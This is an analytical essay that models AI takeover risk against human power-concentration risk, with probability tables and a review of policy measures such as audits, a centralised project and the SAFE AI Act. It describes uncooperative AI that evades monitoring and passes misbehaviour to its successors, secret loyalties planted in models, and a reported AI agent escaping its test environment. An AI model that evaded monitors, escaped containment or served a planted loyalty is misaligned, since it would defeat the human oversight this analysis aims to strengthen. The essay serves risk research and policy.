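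In the sixth step, Murray and colleagues draw each complete sample from a single expert, which preserves the connections among that expert's views. This matters a great deal for a joint model because disagreement among experts can create a correlation that none of them individually believes in. Suppose one expert puts P(M) at 0.50 and P(K) at 0.60, another puts them at 0.10 and 0.20, and both consider M and K independent. The averages are 0.30 and 0.40, as in the worked table. Averaging first gives a probability of 0.12 that both are present. Taking one expert at a time gives 0.30 for the first and 0.02 for the second, an average of 0.16. This is the correlated version of the table, in which the probability of AI takeover is 13.8 percent instead of 12.6 percent.

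The cyber method only partly applies to takeovers. It makes sense to multiply the number of cyberattacks by their chance of success because their damage adds up, whereas a lasting takeover can happen only once. Three independent takeover attempts with a 10 percent chance each give an expected 0.3 successes, but only a 27 percent chance of at least one.

The network is also too sparse to show how likely one stage is to succeed given that another has, and a joint model of takeovers exists largely to answer questions of that kind. The methodology paper includes loss of control among the risks the method should suit, but makes no such claim for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The drift towards concentrated power is probably one of these diffuse risks.

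Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities for risks with little or no history. Engineers can calculate the risk at a nuclear plant from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts, and an AI system may fail in new ways.

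Probability bands would better reflect how little anyone knows, but they would defeat most of the purpose of a joint model. The two takeover probabilities in the worked table, 12.6 and 11.1 percent, would both fall in the 10 to 100 percent band, as would the total before and after the alignment research that lowered it by 2.9 points.

### A simulation of control over AI

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a model that starts from data on how current AI behaves and calculates what happens as AI does more of the work of building AI. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* introduces the model without equations.

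The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of AI. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce successors that also misbehave. People also do some of the building, but their share shrinks as AI labour grows.

Each pool reproduces itself, at equal rates in the central estimate. Cooperative AI and people also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, for example through mistakes in training. The central estimate for this "leakage" is 6.2 percent. Cooperative AI and people build tools that detect misbehaviour, and developers gradually fix what the tools find. Uncooperative AI works on evading detection, and AI also becomes harder to monitor as it becomes more complex.

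EleutherAI estimated from company reports that about 2.5 percent of current AI behaviour is visibly uncooperative. Assuming that monitoring catches half of such behaviour, it put the true figure at 5 percent. On the central path this rises to about 25 percent and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it says the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

The share stops rising at 25 percent because repairs then offset the leak from cooperative AI. Cooperative AI makes up 75 percent of the labour at that point and leaks 6.2 percent of its output, which adds about 4.7 points to the 25 that the uncooperative pool reproduces, for a total of 29.7. Monitoring catches about a third of this, down from half originally because evasion has grown, and developers have fixed a little over half of what it catches. Repairs therefore block about 19 percent of the 29.7 points,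 which leaves 24. Some of the blocked work is wasted, so total output is about 96 points instead of 100, and 24 out of 96 is again 25 percent.

The result depends heavily on the settings.

| Change to the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Leakage about half as high | under 10% |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces about 30 percent less effectively | under 10% |
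| About three times as much monitoring | under 10% |
| Repairs about six times as fast | under 10%, but never much below 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on | about 1.5% |

The last row is the most troubling for forecasting. Most misbehaviour today does not reproduce itself, but EleutherAI treats all of it as if it does because it expects self-reproducing misbehaviour to become more common. EleutherAI agrees that this assumption is crude.

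When EleutherAI drew the uncertain settings at random from wide ranges, 35 percent of the simulated worlds stayed below the 10 percent line. The other 65 percent is not a probability of AI takeover, because a world in which 15 percent of AI labour is uncooperative might never have a takeover. The model also works properly only while cooperative labour is a large majority, and it leaves out battles between the pools and policy changes in response to bad news. Using it in a joint model would require an estimate of the chance of a takeover at each level of uncooperative labour.

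The simulation may be more useful as a warning system. EleutherAI looked at "parity", the point when AI labour doubles the speed of AI development. When visible misbehaviour at parity is at or below its current level, 60 percent of the simulated worlds turn out well, compared with 29 percent when it is above that level. But every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same, so a clean record doesn't prove that things are going well.

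Parity may be close. The central path starts with AI speeding up development by 20 percent and reaches parity in about a year. The AI Futures Project's November estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic would put that company 70 percent of the way to parity. At the five-month doubling time that EleutherAI assumes, the rest would take two or three months.

### Who commands the cooperative labour

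EleutherAI's model covers misalignment but not power concentration. In it, a world counts as a success if 95 percent of AI labour is cooperative, even if all of that labour obeys one person. EleutherAI says that it is not modelling whether outcomes are good overall.

A joint version would have to split cooperative labour by who commands it. Suppose a small group directs 60 percent of cooperative labour. If uncooperative labour settles at 25 percent, the group commands 45 percent of all AI labour. If better monitoring keeps uncooperative labour at 8 percent, the group's share rises to 55 percent. The worked table shows the same side effect of alignment research.

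Secret loyalties would be hard to classify in the model, which defines misbehaviour by what audits would flag and, ideally, by what developers would not want. An AI that serves the executive who planted its loyalty is doing what one developer wanted. Whether audits count it as uncooperative depends on who designs them. If they do, extra monitoring would reduce both risks.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation of the other half of the problem. In it, the share of power that AI companies hold grows with their lead in capabilities, the value of the labour that AI replaces and their share of the market. Public awareness builds as unemployment rises, after a delay of a year and a half. New laws follow two and a half years later. Meanwhile, the companies spend more on lobbying, and this weakens the laws:

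effective resistance = strength of policy × (1 − political capture)

If policy reaches 40 percent of full strength and capture reaches 80 percent, effective resistance is only 8 percent. In every scenario in the post, resistance is below 8 percent when the companies' share of power reaches 60 percent. The post says that resistance can turn negative, but under the formula this would require capture above 100 percent.

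The companies reach 60 percent of power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers. The author would not be surprised if these dates were wrong by three to five years, and says the capture mechanism has the least evidence of any part. The 55 to 65 percent estimate is the author's judgement, not a count of simulated worlds.

The most important setting is how much a lead in AI helps the leader get further ahead. The post cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but two companies on the same growth curve would stay the same number of months apart. The lead among American companies has changed hands several times since 2024, so a small lead has not reliably grown so far. The simulation also treats the companies as a single bloc.

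The model's author knew of little other quantitative work on this kind of concentration and asked readers for pointers. The model has no variable for misalignment, and EleutherAI's model has none for who is in charge.

Joining the two would be harder than adding a column, because they measure time differently. EleutherAI measures progress by the growth of AI labour. A faster takeoff speeds up leakage, monitoring and evasion equally, so takeoff speed drops out of EleutherAI's equations, and slow and fast takeoffs follow the same path on different dates.

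Legislatures and courts don't speed up with AI. In the concentration simulation, four years pass between visible unemployment and a new law. In that time, AI labour grows almost 800-fold if it doubles every five months, and about 28-fold if it doubles every ten. A combined model would therefore need takeoff speed again, because concentration risk would depend partly on institutions that work at human pace.

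EleutherAI also connects the risks, arguing that giving a regulator the power to stop all AI development would centralise a great deal of power, whereas anyone can share a warning that control is slipping. It hopes that a good warning system could partly replace central control. In the worked table, this would lower P(M) without raising P(K).

### Checking models of events that have not happened

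Nobody can test a takeover model against past cases the way insurers test flood models against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues note that the outcomes that would validate takeover models are the ones the models are supposed to help prevent.

They suggest partial checks, such as varying each input to see whether the answer changes much, or testing whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

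Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that researchers should build several models instead of one. Weather forecasters already combine models and give more weight to those with a better record. Takeover models have no record, so any weights would be a matter of judgement. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that disagree about the size of a risk may still be useful if they rank the possible responses in the same order.

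The two versions of the worked table pass this test in one respect. Eliminating concentrated access lowers the total risk by 2.5 points more than eliminating misalignment does, whether the causes are independent or correlated. If human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the order reverses in both versions. Eliminating misalignment then reduces the expected loss by 12.2 points in one version and 13.3 in the other, while eliminating concentrated access reduces it by 4.4 and 5.5. The ranking depends on how bad each takeover would be, and hardly at all on the correlation.

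Agreement between the models is weaker evidence when they share a blind spot, and both versions have the same outcome probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also warn that most risk models cover only a few scenarios, so the totals from these models are better read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help identify the main dangers but can't show that a system is safe.

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help, because a complicated model built on poor data can look more accurate than it is. Researchers could save effort by sharing standard components, just as cybersecurity researchers share a catalogue of the steps in an attack. No equivalent catalogue exists yet for loss of control.

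## Scoring interventions on both risks

Assuming away misalignment or concentrated access is a useful test of a model, but no real measure eliminates either. Real measures change P(M) and P(K) by uncertain amounts, and many change both, so each measure needs a score for each risk. A cross-effect is the change in one takeover risk caused by a measure aimed at the other.

In the discussion of the coup report, the participant who defended Davidson's footnote agreed that people should be very cautious about reducing the risk of human takeover in ways that increase the risk of AI takeover. The participant then went through specific measures and judged that most of them reduce both risks. The table below lists those measures and adds wide release and a slowdown.

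| Measure | AI takeover | Human takeover | Mechanism | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Lowers | Lowers | Auditors search AI systems for hidden goals, including planted ones | Discussion participant, 80,000 Hours |
| Security against tampering | Lowers | Lowers | Insiders find it harder to plant loyalties, and misaligned AI finds it harder to shape its successors | Discussion participant, 80,000 Hours |
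| Monitoring of internal use | Lowers | Lowers | Guardrails and control measures catch misuse by staff and misbehaviour by AI | Discussion participant |
| Transparency about capabilities | Probably lowers | Lowers | Outsiders learn how strong unreleased systems are and what companies do with large amounts of computing power | Discussion participant, 80,000 Hours |
| Rules for military and government use | Lowers | Lowers | Clear limits leave officials and AI systems less room to exploit a deployment | Discussion participant |
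| One centralised project | Probably lowers | Raises | Less pressure to skimp on safety, but fewer outsiders able to check the project | Discussion participant, as a guess about the signs |
| Wide release of models | Disputed | Lowers | Narrows the gap between insiders and everyone else, but spreads dangerous abilities | 80,000 Hours, where release is safe |
| Slowdown or moratorium | Lowers | Depends on who enforces it | Gives safety work and institutions more time, but may give the enforcer great power | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing |

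These signs are judgements, and nobody has measured the sizes.

### Measures that lower both risks

The participant thought security could be crucial because a company's current models help build the next ones. An insider who can alter that process undetected can plant a loyalty in every later model, and a misaligned AI with the same access can pass on its own goals. Controls that stop the insider also make it harder for the AI to pass on its goals.

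An audit's effect on the risk of human takeover depends on who employs the auditor. A company's executives are among the people who might plant a secret loyalty in its models, so an auditor who answers only to them is a weak check on that risk, though a useful one on accidental misalignment. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking them to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That makes audits more common, but companies that choose their own auditors may not choose tough ones.

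Of the measures on this list, the participant was least sure about transparency. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that transparency would get in its way. The participant replied that no company deserves that much trust. It also matters who gets the information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Such testing may help officials spot a misaligned model, but it does little to help the public watch the officials.

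### Halving concentrated access

Suppose a package of such measures halved the probability of concentrated access, from 0.40 to 0.20, and had no effect on misalignment. M and K are independent, as in the original worked table.

| State | Probability before | Probability after | AI takeover after | Human takeover after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and K | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| M only | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.072 | 0 |
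| K only | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.108 | 0.073 |

Human takeover falls from 11.1 to 7.3 percent, and AI takeover falls from 12.6 to 10.8 percent. The expected loss falls by 1.8 + 3.8w points. The 1.8-point cross-effect comes entirely from the assumption that misaligned AI is twice as likely to take over when a small group has unchecked control.

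Audits should lower both probabilities. If they cut each by a tenth, to 0.27 and 0.36, the probability of AI takeover falls by 1.6 points and that of human takeover by 0.4, a total gain of 2.0 points at w = 1. Counting only the effect on misalignment would give a gain of 0.9 points, because lowering P(M) alone makes human takeover slightly more likely. In this example, looking for planted loyalties therefore more than doubles an audit's value.

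### One centralised project

Some AI governance plans would merge all Western AGI development into a single project. The fullest analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on how a merger would affect racing, power and security.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could ease a race between several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

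The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the dangerous moment. But China might respond by centralising too, or try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if American leaders had presented the merger to voters as the way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a long lead.

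A single project would concentrate power further for three reasons. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be left with weaker ones. And the government, which has only one president, would be more closely entangled with one project than with five. Forethought expects that a single project could more easily keep privileged access to the best systems, and probably more easily install secret loyalties.

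A single project has fewer systems to secure and could draw on the government's best protection. It is also a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier. A big enough project could even have more points of entry than several small ones, because larger projects have more staff and buildings. Forethought thinks a merger would probably stop theft by weaker attackers but might not stop China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive.

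Forethought's best guess is that centralising is probably bad on balance because of power concentration. It is more confident that the answer is very unclear and that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. Forethought notes that its guess could be wrong if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, if China can't keep up, or if only a centralised project can protect its models. It had not modelled the tradeoff between the two risks, and its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many others do.

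The worked table can serve as a crude version of the missing model. If a merger eases the race enough to lower P(M) from 0.30 to 0.24 but raises P(K) from 0.40 to 0.60, the probability of AI takeover falls from 12.6 to 11.5 percent and the probability of human takeover rises from 11.1 to 15.9 percent. The merger is worth it only if the 1.1-point drop in AI takeover risk matters more than the 4.8-point rise in human takeover risk, which requires w below about 0.22.

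The gain is small because lower misalignment alone would bring the probability of AI takeover down to 10.1 percent, but more concentrated access raises it again by 1.4 points. Someone who rejects the assumption that concentrated access helps misaligned AI would accept the merger at any w below 0.37. Someone who keeps that assumption but starts out much more worried about misalignment, with a P(M) of 0.60 that the merger cuts by the same fifth, would accept it at any w below about 0.47.

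### The case for a well-designed project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress note, is more favourable to central control. It proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI together and ban frontier training elsewhere. The main attraction is that even a short monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, when safety work would be most valuable and AI systems could do much of it.

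The design draws on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and all would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would have 15 percent between them, so all nine founders together would only just reach two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include when to deploy a model and how to limit its goals so that it is not loyal to any one country or person. The list does not include how the project's own staff use its models before deployment, which is where a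 coup from inside would probably start.

The note's author tentatively considered such a project the best feasible option, but listed power concentration among the main worries and has since become more hesitant. The author now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either development would make the monopoly's extra time less valuable.

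With invented values for several kinds of project, the worked table gives the following.

| Kind of project | P(M) | P(K) | AI takeover | Human takeover | Better than the status quo if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects, as now | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12.6% | 11.1% | |
| One project | 0.24 | 0.60 | 11.5% | 15.9% | below 0.22 |
| One project, and a faster race with China cancels the safety gain | 0.30 | 0.60 | 14.4% | 14.9% | never |
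| One project with strong checks | 0.24 | 0.45 | 10.4% | 12.9% | below 1.2 |
| Coalition with strong checks and time to pause | 0.18 | 0.45 | 7.8% | 13.7% | below 1.8 |

The rows with one project differ more from each other than the first of them differs from the status quo. Forethought makes the same point qualitatively, and would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a merger. For example, a central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that adapt and sell them. If there are several projects, they might need a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model.

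The interventions in the last two rows depend on untested checks. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed robust enough, and asked what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks. Competition depends less on goodwill, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers.

### Wide release and dangerous capabilities

One way to stop a small group from having exclusive access is to give everybody access. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum bet that most measures against power concentration would do net harm because they would spread highly destructive technologies that nobody can adequately defend against. The critic also asked why anyone should work on spreading AI when companies that release model weights and governments that fund commercialisation already do so on a vast scale.

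The objection is strong against releasing weights, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. 80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. The objection is much weaker against audits, security or rules for the military, because those measures give no one new capabilities, and stronger security makes existing ones less likely to spread.

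The two-takeover model leaves out engineered pandemics, so it overstates the benefit of wide release. Let b be the extra probability, in percentage points, of a misuse catastrophe as bad as an AI takeover. If release halves P(K), the net gain is 1.8 + 3.8w − b. Before subtracting b, the gain is 2.2 points at w = 0.1 and 5.6 points at w = 1. A release that added three points of misuse risk would therefore look harmful to someone with w = 0.1 and worthwhile to someone with w = 1.

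Several options lie between secrecy and open weights. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer either to sell cheap access to models close to its best while keeping the weights, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Either would limit the leader's advantage without making the most dangerous system available to everyone.

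In practice, people often argue for open release for reasons other than these two risks. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release weights so that they don't lose market share to Chinese ones. Government policy has also favoured openness. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the voluntary federal review of advanced models would skip lower-cost open models.

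### Slowing down

A slowdown gives safety researchers more rounds of testing, and in a race game it can be stable if the players fear losing control enough. Its effect on the risk of human takeover depends partly on whether training or release is delayed. If a company delays training a new model, insiders and outsiders keep using much the same systems. If it trains the model and delays only the release, insiders have the new system to themselves for longer.

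Anthropic's recent steps are mostly of the first kind. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company is postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the fast takeoff considered earlier, at nine times the normal pace, 14 days equals about four months of ordinary progress.

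A moratorium goes further and needs an enforcer. In September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). An effective ban would greatly lower both risks, because both kinds of takeover start with superhuman AI. If only one country obeyed the ban, the danger would remain elsewhere, and if the department exempted its own government's projects, it would come close to creating the centralised project.

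OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a version of this worry in August. He said that people so frightened of losing control of AI that they want to protect the world may decide to trade away a lot of liberty, and that this could leave a few people in charge. Wheatley took this as a veiled reference to Amodei, who wants governments to have more power over the industry. Such powers would constrain Altman's company, which is a reason for some suspicion. Still, the mechanism he describes is the one in the table's last row, and it applies to any measure whose enforcer nobody else can check.

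### What happens to priorities

The next table shows how much four of the changes calculated so far reduce expected loss, in percentage points. A negative number means the change increases expected loss.

| Measure | Assumed change | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | P(M) to 0.27, P(K) to 0.36 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Cutting concentrated access | P(K) to 0.20 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
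| Alignment research that leaves AI obedient | P(M) to 0.20 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| One centralised project | P(M) to 0.24, P(K) to 0.60 | 0.6 | −3.7 | −8.6 |

The sizes reflect how much change each row assumes, so they don't show which measure is most cost-effective. They do show how much each result depends on w. Audits score about the same across the values of w, while a merger ranges from mildly good to very bad. People who disagree about the severity of human takeover can therefore still agree to fund audits, but they are unlikely to agree on a merger until they settle w or find a better design.

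Cross-effects also change the argument from neglect. In the worked table, lowering P(M) by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.42 − 0.13w points, and lowering P(K) by one point reduces it by 0.09 + 0.19w points. The terms 0.13w and 0.09 are the cross-effects. The next table shows how many points a researcher working on concentrated access would have to lower P(K) by to do as much good as an alignment researcher who lowers P(M) by one point.

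| Severity weight w | Counting only the intended effect | Counting cross-effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

For someone who thinks human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, neglect would have to make the next researcher on power concentration 22 times as effective if cross-effects are ignored, but only about four times as effective if they are counted. A field of a few dozen people might be neglected enough for a fourfold gain, though nobody has measured it. Counting cross-effects also lowers the score of measures that reduce one risk but raise the other. A campaign to stop a merger looks better the more neglected it is, but its score falls once the analyst subtracts the AI takeovers that the merger would have prevented.

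People who accept the displacement argument dispute the 0.09. If a small group with unchecked control would restrain misaligned AI, that term is negative. Lowering P(K) would then do net harm at a low enough w, however neglected that work is.

80,000 Hours warns that publicising how a small group might seize power could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each tries to move first. None of these figures include that risk. It is another reason to favour audits and transparency rules, which are less useful to a plotter than detailed accounts of how a coup would work.

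### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon after. The act combines several measures from the first table. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

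Testing before internal deployment should lower both risks, because companies use their strongest systems internally for months before releasing them. Limits on growth would make a fast takeoff less likely, and a fast takeoff raises both M and K. Liability for unintended actions would mainly affect misalignment risk, since a model that helps its developer seize power is doing what the developer intended.

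The bill would also give officials new powers. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier. The model can include this by splitting concentrated access into a company route and a government route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company leaders gain unchecked control with probability 0.25 and officials with probability 0.20, independently. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40, as in the worked table. Suppose also that the bill halves the probability of the company route to 0.125 and lowers P(M) to 0.25.

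| Case | P(M) | P(K) | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bill | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Bill, government route stays at 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Bill, government route rises to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 10.4% | 11.5% |

The bill reduces total risk in both cases, but slightly raises the risk of human takeover in the second. An evaluation limited to companies would not include this increase.

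Several details of the proposals matter for the government route. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent organisations to verify models, which avoids giving officials inside access but may make the tests weaker. The SAFE sponsors promise due process and leave states free to pass stronger laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal a floor in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). State laws would preserve some independent oversight if a federal regulator fell under one person's control.

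Timing may matter more. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Until the measures began, one official could stop some companies' models and not others', without the standards and evaluators that would help outsiders judge whether the choice was fair.

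### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman told an interviewer in September that losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power were the two dangers that could derail AI (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

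A limit that every company respected would work like the mutual pause in a race game. It would give everyone time for alignment research, and laggards could catch up while the leader waited at the limit, which should reduce any one company's advantage. Lowering P(M) to 0.20 raises the risk of human takeover unless P(K) also falls to about 0.34. A common limit might lower P(K) that far by closing the gaps between companies, but alignment research alone would not.

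The proposed measure addresses misalignment but not power concentration. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do. Neither perplexity nor the ability to monitor models shows who may use a model or whose orders it follows. A company could stay below the limit while three executives had sole use of its best system. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, relies on competition to help prevent a concentration of power, but competition between companies does little to stop the government that regulates them all from seizing power.

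The proposal also leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that cheated. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its test environment, and that this hurt the company because its rivals carried on. Companies will hesitate to pause again unless they can verify that others are doing the same. If a government does the checking, officials gain another route to concentrated access. If the companies set up their own inspectorate, it would need to be independent of their executives to catch a secret loyalty as well as a broken limit.
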